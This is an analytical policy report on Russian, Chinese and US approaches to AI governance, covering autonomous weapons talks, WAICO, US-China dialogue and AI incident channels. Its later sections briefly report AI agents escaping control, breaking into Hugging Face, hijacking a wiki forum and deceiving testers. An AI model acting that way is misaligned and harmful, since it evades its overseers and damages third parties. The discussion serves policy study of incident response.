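Consensus also lets one country block a decision everyone else supports. In March 2022, soon after the invasion of Ukraine, Russia refused to accept the expert group's agenda, so delegates could meet only informally. The group's later mandate was to draft elements of a possible agreement, without deciding whether it would be binding, and to report to the treaty's review conference in November 2026. That conference also works by consensus, so Russia or any other party could block negotiations there. The UN Secretary-General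 and the Red Cross had asked for a binding treaty by the end of 2026.

Supporters of a treaty took the subject to the General Assembly in 2023 because it decides by majority. In 2024 they won 166 votes, and only Belarus and North Korea joined Russia in voting against. Russia opposed resolution 79/239, on military AI in general, for the same reason. The resolution affirmed that international law applies to military AI and asked governments for their views, so Russia was objecting more to a new discussion it could not veto than to any duty in the text.

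### China's narrow definition

China announced in 2018 that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on developing them. In a 2022 paper for the expert group it explained which weapons it considers unacceptable. They have five characteristics:

- **Lethality.** The weapon carries enough force to kill.
- **Full autonomy.** No human intervenes at any point while it carries out its task.
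- **No way to stop it.** Once somebody has started it, nobody can end the mission.
- **Indiscriminate effect.** It kills regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
- **Evolution.** It learns from its surroundings and extends its abilities beyond what humans expected.

A weapon that lacks any one of these characteristics falls outside the category. For example, China's definition does not cover a swarm of drones that an operator can recall, even if the swarm chooses and attacks people without anyone approving each target. It also would not cover a drone with fixed software, because the drone learns nothing new after launch.

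Few armies would want to build a weapon that meets all five conditions, since it would endanger its owner as much as the enemy. The proposal is weak as arms control because China could sign a ban on such weapons without giving up anything the People's Liberation Army is known to be working on.

Before ChatGPT came out, a Chinese diplomatic paper described a weapon that nobody can stop and that develops abilities nobody expected. This is close to the loss of control that AI safety researchers describe. Most other governments discussing such weapons at the time were focused on targeting. A ban in China's terms would protect few civilians from drones, but it would establish that some AI systems are unacceptable because people cannot stop them.

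China has also been more willing than Russia to consider new rules. In 2021 it sent the UN a position paper on military AI, which Shchepin (2026) describes as the first UN document devoted to the subject in the *Rossiiskaya Gazeta* article *Симфония глобального сотрудничества*. The paper asked states not to use AI to start wars, to keep humans in control of weapons, and to build an international regime for military AI that would prevent serious harm or "even catastrophe" for humanity. Shchepin praises the paper but doesn't mention that Russia considers existing law sufficient.

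It is harder to explain why China endorsed the general appeal of the 2023 REAIM summit but not the more detailed texts of 2024 and 2026. The 2024 blueprint mentioned human control over the use of nuclear weapons, but Xi agreed to that principle with President Biden two months later, so it was probably not the main obstacle. The change fits better with a preference for general principles over detailed ones, especially in a forum that other countries run.

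### The UN bodies both governments support

UN General Assembly resolution 79/325 (2025) created two bodies that deal only with civilian AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who summarise existing research once a year without prescribing policy. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a discussion forum for governments.

The panel reads published research and cannot demand access to a model, and its mandate excludes military AI, Russia's main concern. These limits help explain why Moscow and Beijing were comfortable with the panel. It presented its first findings in July 2026. In the Russian summary of its preliminary report (2026), the panel promises a "balanced" analysis, meaning one that assesses the evidence without undue optimism or pessimism.

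The United States was the strongest opponent of the UN's scientific panel on AI. *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports an overwhelming vote in favour, with only the United States and Paraguay against. Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, had told the Security Council in 2025 that his government rejected attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI. An annual summary of research is far from central control, but the vote made it easy for China to present itself as the UN's defender.

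### What China proposes

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. Its safety measures include testing AI according to its level of risk and keeping it under human control. The Initiative also supports every country's equal right to develop and use AI, whatever the country's size or social system, and opposes forming exclusive groups or obstructing other countries' progress. It also opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion, spread disinformation or interfere in other countries' internal affairs, which applies the older idea of information security to AI.

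Chinese Premier Li Qiang presented the Global AI Governance Action Plan in July 2025. It covers practical matters such as computing infrastructure, open-source software, data and energy use. Its safety section proposes shared systems for testing AI, exchanging information about threats and responding to emergencies. These proposals are the part of Chinese policy closest to what AI safety researchers want from diplomacy, but the plan sets no deadlines and does not assign the work to anyone.

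Meanwhile, China built support among poorer countries. Its 2024 resolution on capacity-building (helping countries acquire the skills and equipment to use AI) passed with American support. That December, China set up a Group of Friends at the UN to promote the same aim, and about 80 states joined, by Shchepin's count.

### WAICO

China also wanted a permanent organisation. Its Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental body based in Shanghai (*Signing Ceremony*, 2026). Under the founding agreement, WAICO is to promote cooperation and global governance, and keep AI developing in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction".

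Twenty-nine states, including Russia, signed the treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization on 16 July 2026. The others included 12 states from Asia, 10 from Africa, Belarus and Serbia from Europe, and Brazil, Cuba and Venezuela from Latin America, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*. At the end of July, Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed at a group meeting with China's Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin (2026). *又有多国签署* (2026), from the Beijing news site Qianlong, also lists Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica as signatories. By 9 November there were 38 founding members, according to a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman quoted by the business outlet Yicai (2026).

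China was the first to ratify the agreement creating the World AI Cooperation Organisation, by a decision of its legislature's Standing Committee (2026) on 6 November. Kazakov reports in *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (2026) that Russia's prime minister signed a decree accepting the agreement, which was published on 18 November. In November, Chinese officials were still talking about getting the organisation started.

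The agreement establishing the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization covers its functions, structure, decision-making and membership, according to Xinhua's *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026). The functions include harmonising technical standards, making AI products work together and supporting open-source software, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), by the RCC, a communications body of mostly post-Soviet states, six of which signed the agreement. Neither account mentions a power to inspect developers, test models or penalise members. Xinhua assures governments that joining will not bring "unnecessary constraints and restrictions" on their AI development or stop them from working with others.

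**Safety and development.** Safety is in WAICO's statement of aims but is not one of the three priorities that Xinhua lists for its work. The priorities are:

1. Training, joint research and technical cooperation, so that developing countries get access to AI.
2. Matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and encouraging joint industrial and open-source projects.
3. Supporting the UN and its development goals.

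The conference that launched WAICO had a similar emphasis. Beijing Review's text of the *Chair's Statement* (2026) opens with innovation, the use of AI in industry and households, open source, data, and sustainability. The participants called for urgent action on the "unfair distribution of power" in AI. Xi's speech that week gave more space to safety.

Judging by its published priorities so far, WAICO looks more like a development agency combined with a trade fair than China's main vehicle for AI safety, which the newsletter Geopolitechs predicted it would become. Its second priority would suit Chinese companies that want to sell models abroad. WAICO could still become useful for safety through its work on standards, because a common method for testing agents would need an organisation like it to spread it.

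*Более 25 стран договорились о создании организации по сотрудничеству в сфере ИИ* (2026), in *Rossiiskaya Gazeta*, presents WAICO as a way to cooperate in high technology and prevent digital inequality, which the AI race could make worse. Russia, which has joined WAICO, has an obvious interest in both goals because it struggles to buy advanced chips.

### What they say together

Putin and Xi agreed to hold regular consultations on AI in their joint statement of May 2024, and objected to countries that use technological monopolies and sanctions to hold back others. In October 2026, the two countries' heads of government promised in the communiqué from their annual meeting to follow the development of AI together and share experience of regulating it, as Grudtsinov reports in *Россия и Китай договорились обмениваться опытом регулирования искусственного интеллекта* (2026). They promised to do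 this while respecting state sovereignty and each country's right to regulate AI under its own laws.

The promise could lead Russian officials to learn from China how to turn "traditional values" into a test for chatbots, or to learn from China's advice on AI agents, a subject Putin raised the following month. Grudtsinov's report mentions neither, but China has much longer experience with content than with agents, and that experience is easier to copy.

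Both countries have also signed declarations with larger groups. In July 2025 the leaders of BRICS, which also includes Brazil, India and South Africa, issued a statement in Rio de Janeiro calling for AI governance centred on the UN, fair access for developing countries, and respect for each state's right to make its own rules. A text from the Shanghai Cooperation Organization's leaders, translated in Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*, concentrates on infrastructure, training and investment, much of it "on a voluntary basis". It mentions both China's Group of Friends and the AI Journey conference run by Russia's Sber.

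### Do they form a bloc?

Zhang Hanhui, China's ambassador in Moscow, thinks Russia and China have a single position. In an article for *Komsomolskaya Pravda* (2026), he cites Russia's decision to join WAICO as proof and contrasts it with the conduct of countries that turn technology into a weapon. Russian state media agree. Sputnik's *Russia and China Move to Shape a Fairer Global AI Order* (2026) contrasts equal access and technological sovereignty with control by a few Western governments and companies.

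Russia and China can fairly be described as a bloc on access, export controls and the role of the UN, but not on weapons. They split over resolution 79/239, which only Russia and North Korea opposed. BRICS members do not vote together on weapons either. India joined Russia in opposing the 2023 resolution on autonomous weapons, while Brazil wants a treaty.

Russia and China also talk about technological sovereignty differently. Ambassador Zhang wrote that no state can secure it alone, and offered WAICO as a place to pool strengths. Putin wants Russia to control its own models because foreign partners can leave. A Russian official could reasonably ask whether depending on Chinese models would be much safer than depending on American ones. China has less reason to worry about such dependence because it is a supplier.

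Russia and China differ most over what makes AI dangerous. China signed the Bletchley Declaration, which mentions catastrophic harm, and proposed international emergency procedures in its Action Plan. After Anthropic's chief executive called for a global slowdown that would include China, Beijing agreed that AI must stay safe and under control, according to Euronews' *China says it backs global framework for AI safety* (2026). Russia has made no comparable proposal. The two governments can be understood as partners that share complaints about the United States but otherwise follow their own interests.

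### Sovereignty or exclusion?

Critics suspect that talk of sovereignty is a way to avoid scrutiny, and the Global AI Governance Initiative gives some support to that suspicion. Its clause against interference could protect a small country from a foreign deepfake campaign, but it could also be used to treat a foreign study of how Chinese chatbots answer questions about Taiwan as interference. Like the 2009 information-security treaty, the text does not distinguish between such cases.

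But a country can invoke sovereignty and still accept outside scrutiny. Governments exercise their sovereignty when they agree to inspections, and both Russia and China admit international inspectors to chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The United States also dislikes outside bodies, as its vote on the scientific panel showed. Stronger evidence for the critics is what Russia and China leave out. WAICO's announced functions include no inspections, and the October communiqué protects each country's freedom to regulate but sets no minimum standard.

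The complaint about exclusion has firmer evidence. In 2024 the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI found that 118 countries belonged to none of seven international AI initiatives outside the UN, and only seven countries belonged to all of them. China was also not a founding member of the network of AI safety institutes that the United States launched that November, although it was already training some of the world's most capable models. In the World Internet Conference's 2025 report, Zeng, Wang and colleagues conclude that AI safety needs a framework centred on the UN. António Guterres similarly said at the WAICO launch that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries" (Xinhua, *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026).

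WAICO only partly addresses China's complaint, since more than 150 UN members had not joined by November 2026. But WAICO is open to them, and China has supported the UN bodies in which every member already has a seat, so its complaint is consistent with most of its votes.

Russia's case against Western-led forums is much weaker. It wants to keep autonomous weapons out of the General Assembly, which includes every country, and prefers a smaller body where the consensus rule gives it a veto. For most of the 166 states that outvoted Russia in 2024, Moscow's insistence on consensus, rather than a Western club, was the obstacle to being heard on these weapons.

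## What have China and the United States agreed about AI?

China and the United States have agreed to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, to hold talks on AI, and to open a channel for AI incidents. The American treasury secretary says they also agreed at a meeting in November 2026 that humans must take part in military decisions, but the Chinese account of the meeting does not include this. Neither government seems to have published working rules for the talks or the channel.

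### From Lima to Beijing

President Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024 and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is the narrowest and clearest of the commitments because it concerns a single decision. It does not limit the use of AI in the early-warning systems that inform that decision.

Broader talks between the two governments on AI, held in a single round in Geneva in 2024, had made no meaningful progress. In ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*, an expert discussion from June 2026, one contributor notes that foreign ministry officials led the Chinese delegation instead of technical experts, but takes the Lima commitment as evidence that Washington and Beijing can still agree on limited, specific subjects. How much the commitment means to Trump is less certain, because his government later voted against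 a UN resolution on AI in nuclear command systems, though a country can oppose a UN text and still keep humans in charge.

Anthropic's Mythos model was probably the biggest factor in restarting the talks. In April 2026 the company announced that it would not release Mythos to the public because the model posed too great a danger to cybersecurity. Members of the US administration, which had opposed restrictions on AI companies, began to say that some regulation might be wise. Chinese officials asked for access to the model and did not get it.

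Trump visited Beijing the next month. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced there that talks would begin between the "two AI superpowers", which would work out best practices for keeping such models away from "nonstate actors". Trump was vaguer when he spoke to reporters on the flight home. "We talked about possibly working together for guardrails," he said, according to The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia’s chips with Xi* (2026). Asked which guardrails, he answered, "Standard guardrails that we talk about all the time."

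The Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, confirmed that the two countries would set up a government dialogue on AI, but gave no further details. Only the Americans stated a purpose for it, which was to prevent misuse, not loss of control.

Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) credits the summit with making the discussion of AI more pragmatic. The Next Web called Trump's remarks more of a procedural signal than a policy announcement. That description seems more accurate, since the leaders had agreed to little beyond holding talks.

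### The Washington summit and "super intelligence"

Officials next discussed AI in New York on 20 September, at talks mainly about trade. Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, and both governments published the results. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts, which are nearly identical apart from the name of the technology:

| | White House | China's State Council |
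|---|---|---|
| The talks | "established the U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | agreed on "the establishment of the China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Their subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

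The White House says both sides agreed to call AI "super intelligence," Trump's preferred name for it, as Berkowitz reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The term does not appear in the Chinese text or in the state news agency's report, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). Either Xi politely accepted the term at the meeting and his officials later dropped it, or the White House overstated what he had accepted.

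The White House evidently used "superintelligence" (SI) to mean AI in general, so the difference in wording is mostly branding. But AI researchers use the word for a system far more capable than people at almost everything, and by that definition the American text would set up a dialogue about machines that nobody has built yet. A negotiator could exploit the difference later, for instance by arguing that a deepfake is an AI incident and not an SI incident.

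Neither term defines an incident. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, notes that the White House fact sheet contains no definition. In New York the Americans had proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. That criterion would only partly settle the question, because Chinese doctrine puts political security first, and a foreign chatbot's answer about Taiwan could count as a threat.

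In Washington, Xi told Trump that the two countries could continue their AI dialogue and together guard against "the misuse or malicious use of AI". Bessent's remarks in May had also been about misuse. Two days after the official texts appeared, Beijing called dialogue with Washington an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

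American officials were more guarded. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, supported the talks but warned that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He also rejected any "globalist scheme of control" over AI.

### Shenzhen and the human in the loop

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, for about an hour, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Xinhua's account, which Xiong (2026) republished as *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, has one sentence on AI from each leader. Xi wanted the two countries to coordinate against AI's security risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Trump called for more cooperation in farm products, energy and "super intelligence", and Xinhua kept his term.

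The account contains nothing about military decisions. That part comes from Bessent, who described the meeting to the American broadcaster CNBC the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes him giving three versions of the agreement:

1. Humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes".
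2. AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".
3. "No major military operation should be launched without a human being involved."

The first version covers every military decision, including a drone's choice of target. The other two cover only major decisions, and nobody has defined "major". The third would still let software pick targets by itself once a general had launched the operation. "Involved" is also weaker than "in control", the standard in the Lima commitment, because an officer who glances at a screen and presses a button still counts as involved.

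Xi may not have agreed to this outright, but he probably said something compatible with it. Chinese officials have asked for human control of weapons since at least 2021, and human command is the People's Liberation Army's official line, so he would have conceded little by accepting the principle. But only one side has reported the agreement, through a finance minister in a television interview, so it is a poor basis for predicting what either army will do. It would be a much better one if the Chinese defence ministry repeated it.

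A second claim about Shenzhen has even less support. *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), published by the news aggregator BigGo Finance, reports that the leaders agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. The phrase does not appear in Xinhua's account or in Bessent's remarks as Reuters reported them. BigGo Finance also reports that Trump said the two leaders had talked about superintelligence without going into a definition. Trump had been talking about guardrails since May, so he may well have used the word again, but no list of guardrails has followed.

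Xi's wording shifted from misuse to human control between September and November. This makes it easier to raise loss of control in the talks. The change doesn't imply much more than that, because Xi has used the phrase about human control since 2023.

### What exists beyond the announcements

The officials known to have a role are economic officials. Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side in New York, opposite Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Four days later, a spokesman for China's commerce ministry called this the "first dialogue on AI" under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). That explains why both governments referred to the "next" exchange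 when they announced a new dialogue.

In May, the trade talks seemed unlikely to cover AI. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, noted that the new Board of Trade dealt with "non-sensitive goods" and excluded AI, advanced chips and export controls. The consultation mechanism is a separate and broader forum, so the board's limits don't apply to it, but AI has clearly become more closely connected to the trade talks since May.

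This arrangement has advantages, because Bessent and He Lifeng are senior, can speak for their leaders, and already meet often. But it also makes AI safety depend partly on how trade is going. The tariff truce lasts only until 10 January 2027, as Ng notes in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026), and if it collapsed, the AI talks might stop too. Neither man is a technical expert, and a lack of technical experts was one of the complaints about Geneva.

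In September the two sides separately agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to China's foreign ministry. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) describes the ministry's one-page statement as light on details. A military hotline would be useful if an AI system caused an accident at sea, but the memorandum is not specifically about AI.

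Two American specialists had modest hopes for the November round. In China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment wanted officials to turn the talks into a "structured ongoing dialogue". Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought this was feasible, along with a way to communicate about fast-moving incidents that cross borders. James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, doubted that arms control was the right model, because the two sides perceive the risks differently and lack the data such negotiations need. He preferred standards, principles and guidelines.

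As of early December, neither government appears to have announced that the November round took place. Officials may have met quietly, or they may count the conversation in Shenzhen as that round. Berkowitz wrote in September that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would tell the other. No published procedure seems to have answered either question since.

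### New chip controls in the same week

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to tighten restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips. The measures also cover data centres in other countries where Chinese companies rent computing power. Bessent said afterwards that Nvidia's H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy, under licence, and that China had ordered few while trying to develop its own.

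The meeting went ahead despite the timing, and Xi still asked for closer coordination on AI. Any damage is more likely to come later, during the talks. China's AI Safety Governance Framework lists foreign export controls among the risks of AI, so a Chinese delegate can bring up chips at a dialogue on "risks and benefits" without changing the subject. According to the ChinaFile discussion, American critics had expected Beijing to use talks on AI risk as cover for its objections to the controls. If a delegation of trade officials spends the day on chips, there will be no time left to discuss sandbox escapes.

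Bessent did not think competition affected the military agreement. But in the same interview, he called American companies' lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using. This is an argument for staying ahead whatever China promises, and Chinese officials could make the same argument about Mythos.

The American lead is also shrinking. Bloomberg Intelligence estimated in October that the top Chinese models were about 3 per cent behind their American rivals on benchmark scores, down from 9 per cent in May and 15 per cent earlier in the year. A smaller lead gives Washington more reason to restrict chips, but also more reason to talk, because an accident with a Chinese model could now do nearly as much harm as one with an American model. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts expect the new curbs, the unfinished tariff deal and the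 changed politics in Washington after the midterm elections to test the détente.

### Trump against global rules

On the day he met Xi, Trump told the APEC leaders that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports. The US government has also asked the G20 group of large economies not to govern AI.

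This need not prevent a channel between the two governments, because such a channel gives no outside body power over American companies. But it does make it hard to build anything larger on that channel. China wants AI governance centred on the UN and has founded an organisation of its own, so Beijing would probably see the "drift" that Kratsios rejects as a natural next step.

Suspicion of warnings about AI danger is another obstacle. Before the September summit, Trump dismissed fears of extinction from AI as a "sick conspiracy" to help China win the race. Chinese state-backed media called similar warnings "fearmongering" meant to help the United States win it. Both governments softened their language within weeks, which is encouraging, but such a quick change could also be reversed.

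### Where this leaves Russia

Russia and the United States have no known understanding on AI comparable to any of this. Their best recent opportunity to reach one came on 19 November, when Xi, Putin and Trump held the first summit of the three countries' leaders, also in Shenzhen. Xinhua's *Xi chairs groundbreaking China-Russia-U.S. summit with Putin, Trump* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Xi, Putin and Trump Hold First Trilateral Summit, Issue Peace Declaration* (2026) both list the subjects of the leaders' joint declaration as UN reform, energy security, the jurisdiction of the International Criminal Court and nuclear risks. AI is not among them, although Trump and Xi discussed it with each other that day.

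The omission does not show that Putin refused to discuss AI, because the declaration was modest on every subject. Putin said it set no ambitious goals and would not force countries to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). A simpler explanation is that Washington and Beijing regard AI as a matter for the two countries that build the leading models.

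It is unclear whether Russia has asked to join the US-China dialogue or objected to it. It has reasons to do either. Putin said in October that countries should agree on AI rules in advance, and Russian networks are as exposed as anyone's to a runaway foreign AI agent, so Moscow would benefit from receiving warnings. But a dialogue between "two AI superpowers" implies that Russia is not one, which Putin would find hard to endorse. So far, the closest Russia and the United States have come to agreeing on AI is in opposing UN resolutions on autonomous weapons and nuclear command, and that opposition commits neither country to anything.

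In the summit declaration, the three powers promised to "conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" but set no timetable, Renshaw and Hunnicutt reported for Reuters (2026). Russia could join the Lima commitment during that dialogue without having a frontier model or letting anyone inspect its software. Bessent's broader rule would be harder for Russia to accept, because it insists that each state may decide for itself what human control of a weapon requires.

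## Could these states warn each other of AI incidents?

They probably could, if they start with short messages. A country can act on a warning that a dangerous AI agent is loose even if it doesn't believe every detail. Sharing technical lessons takes more trust, and persuading a rival that an apparent attack was an accident takes the most. China and the United States agreed in September 2026 to create a channel for AI incidents, but they have not said what should be reported through it. Russia has older channels, but none were designed for AI.

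### Incidents, near misses and three kinds of message

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report from a mostly Chinese writing group under Zeng Yi, defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or failure of an AI system causes harm, such as physical injury, disruption to critical infrastructure, infringement of rights or loss of property. The report recommends that countries also share information about near misses, but does not define them. In aviation, a near miss is an event that could easily have caused harm but did not, because of luck or because somebody stepped in.

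By these definitions, the July 2026 attack during AISI's test was probably a near miss, since it did no known harm. A channel that covered only incidents would have excluded it. Near misses also happen more often than disasters and can reveal the same faults. American pilots have been able to report their mistakes confidentially to NASA since 1976, with some protection from penalties, and aviation authorities use the reports to find hazards before they cause deaths.

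Governments could send each other three kinds of message about AI:

- **An urgent warning** tells the other side that an agent is spreading through its servers and how to block it. It has to arrive within hours and can be incomplete.
- **A technical lesson** explains how the agent got out and what would have stopped it. It needs detail but can wait for weeks.
- **Reassurance** tells the other side that a company's agent malfunctioned and that no government ordered an attack. It has to arrive before the other side retaliates, and it is useless if nobody believes it.

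In a speech on 10 November, US treasury secretary Bessent described a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents, within a dialogue meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

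Bessent wants each side to be able to warn the other about its own models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that no public statement explains who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) reports that the Americans kept chip export controls out of their proposal. That was sensible, because export controls could easily take over the wider talks.

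### What became of earlier hotlines

In June 2013 Presidents Obama and Putin agreed on three channels for communicating about cyber incidents. The two countries' computer emergency teams would exchange technical data, a telephone line would connect the White House with Russia's Security Council, and their nuclear risk reduction centres would pass on urgent questions. The centres, which date from the late 1980s, are staffed around the clock and mostly send written notices about missiles.

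The cyber links achieved little. Their working group stopped after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. In October 2016 the Obama administration used the link between the nuclear centres to warn Russia against interfering in the American election. The message got through, but it was an accusation, which Russia denied. In April 2022 a Russian Security Council official said Washington had closed the cyber channel.

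The nuclear notices lasted much longer. In November 2024, when relations were about as bad as they had been for decades, Russia fired a new type of ballistic missile at Ukraine. American officials confirmed that Russia had told the United States shortly beforehand through the nuclear channel. Such notices follow a fixed format and an old agreement, so nobody has to decide in a crisis whether to send one. The Americans can also check them, because their satellites detect the launch. Diplomats could easily give AI notices a fixed format, but satellites can't show whether an AI agent acted on orders.

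The United States has had trouble getting anyone in China to answer its calls. After an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided in April 2001, American officials spent hours trying to reach somebody in Beijing. The two countries set up a defence telephone link in 2008, but in 2021 Kurt Campbell, then President Biden's senior adviser on Asia, complained that the hotlines rang for hours in an empty room. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused to take his American counterpart's call.

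One common explanation is that Chinese officers need approval from the party leadership before they can say anything in a crisis. Another is that Beijing suspects a safety line encourages the Americans to take more risks near its coast. Better equipment would fix neither problem. If the first explanation is right, it could help to send written messages to a technical office that has permission in advance to acknowledge them. The second matters less for AI, because a runaway agent does not involve American patrols near China, although having someone to warn might also encourage a careless developer to take more risks.

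The September summit also produced a promise of a memorandum on military crisis communications. Afterward, Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, described the emphasis on such mechanisms as an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized", ABC News reported. But communication over the earlier lines stopped when relations were bad, so the memorandum's first real test will come when relations next worsen.

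The United Nations has a more modest tool, a directory of contact points for cyber incidents. It opened in May 2024, and more than 100 countries had joined by the end of that year. Each country can name a diplomat and a technical expert, and UN staff send test messages to check that the contacts still work. Members don't have to give a useful reply when contacted. But Russia was one of the directory's main promoters, and adding an AI specialist to each entry would cost almost nothing. Russia has no part in the US-China channel, so the directory is probably its easiest way to start exchanging warnings about AI incidents.

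### What China has at home

A government can only warn others of incidents it knows about, so a foreign channel depends on domestic reporting. China has more of this reporting than its limited public statements on the US channel suggest. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). The researchers take this as evidence that the authorities are seriously considering AI catastrophes, although the entry does not show which ones officials had in mind.

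China's Emergency Response Law divides the management of any emergency into four phases. For a runaway agent, they might work like this:

1. **Prevention and preparedness.** The developer limits the agent's permissions, decides who may shut it down, and rehearses.
2. **Monitoring and early warning.** Staff and automated systems watch for strange behaviour, and cloud companies look for copies of the agent on their machines.
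3. **Response and rescue.** The developer cuts off access, cloud companies suspend the affected servers, and both report to the authorities.
4. **Recovery and reconstruction.** Investigators work out what failed, and the developer changes its safeguards.

In September 2025 the standards body TC260 applied these phases to generative AI in emergency guidelines. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories, taken from a general cybersecurity standard, and four levels of severity. Zhang and colleagues recommend dedicated channels between frontier developers and the government, which suggests the existing ones are not good enough.

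The binding deadlines come from a separate cybersecurity regulation that took effect in November 2025. They are much shorter than those in Western AI rules:

| Where | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| China | A serious cybersecurity incident in critical infrastructure | 1 hour |
| China | A serious cybersecurity incident at most other network operators | 4 hours |
| California | A frontier AI incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
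| New York, from January 2027 | A safety incident at a large AI developer | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code of practice | A serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |

The Western deadlines are specific to AI, while the Chinese ones cover AI only when it causes a cybersecurity incident. An agent that deceived its testers without damaging a network might not trigger a Chinese deadline.

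Deadlines also have no effect until someone notices the problem. The OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face in July had been free for a week before the company found out, according to a Reuters report cited in *OpenAI's rogue agent went on a hacking spree that lasted days* (Moon, 2026). Companies can then delay disclosure. OpenAI kept quiet for weeks about agents that had hijacked a German wiki forum, according to *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* (Collins, 2026). The US government can't warn Germany, let alone China, about an incident it doesn't know about.

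### Why foreigners are wary of telling China about flaws

Since September 2021, China has required companies to report security flaws in their network products to its industry ministry within 48 hours of learning of them. The same regulation restricts publishing a flaw before a fix exists and forbids sharing undisclosed details with foreigners other than the product's maker.

Withholding news of a flaw until there is a fix is good practice, because criminals can exploit a flaw that is published without one. But China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology expects companies to tell it about flaws early. In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a very serious flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of free software, and told the American foundation that maintains it. The ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly reported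 the flaw to the ministry as well.

An unfixed flaw is also a way into every computer that runs the software. In a 2023 report for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso traced how reports to the ministry can reach bodies connected with the Ministry of State Security, which runs hacking operations abroad. They showed that China's spies have access to the reports, but it is harder to establish whether the spies have used a particular one. American intelligence agencies also keep some flaws secret for their own use, but no American law requires every software company to report its flaws to the government within two days.

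This complicates AI warnings because an agent that escapes has often exploited a software flaw. An American official who explains exactly how the agent got out may help a Chinese hacker break into the same software elsewhere. A Chinese company may break the law if it sends the details to a foreign victim who did not make the software.

### What Russia has

Russian operators of critical infrastructure report computer incidents to a national coordination centre belonging to the FSB, the domestic security agency. Rules issued in 2019 gave them three hours to report incidents in the most important systems and 24 hours for the rest. Exchanges with foreign bodies about such incidents are also supposed to go through the centre. A 2024 law on legal experiments with AI provides for commissions to investigate harm, but only within those experiments. No known Russian rule requires developers to report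 an AI agent that has escaped their control.

A foreign AI warning to Russia would therefore most likely go to the FSB centre, which has the technical staff and the legal authority to handle it, unless the Kremlin chooses another recipient. However, the United States has charged FSB officers with hacking, and American companies would be about as reluctant to send the centre details of a flaw as to send them to Chinese state security.

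### The November 2026 proposal

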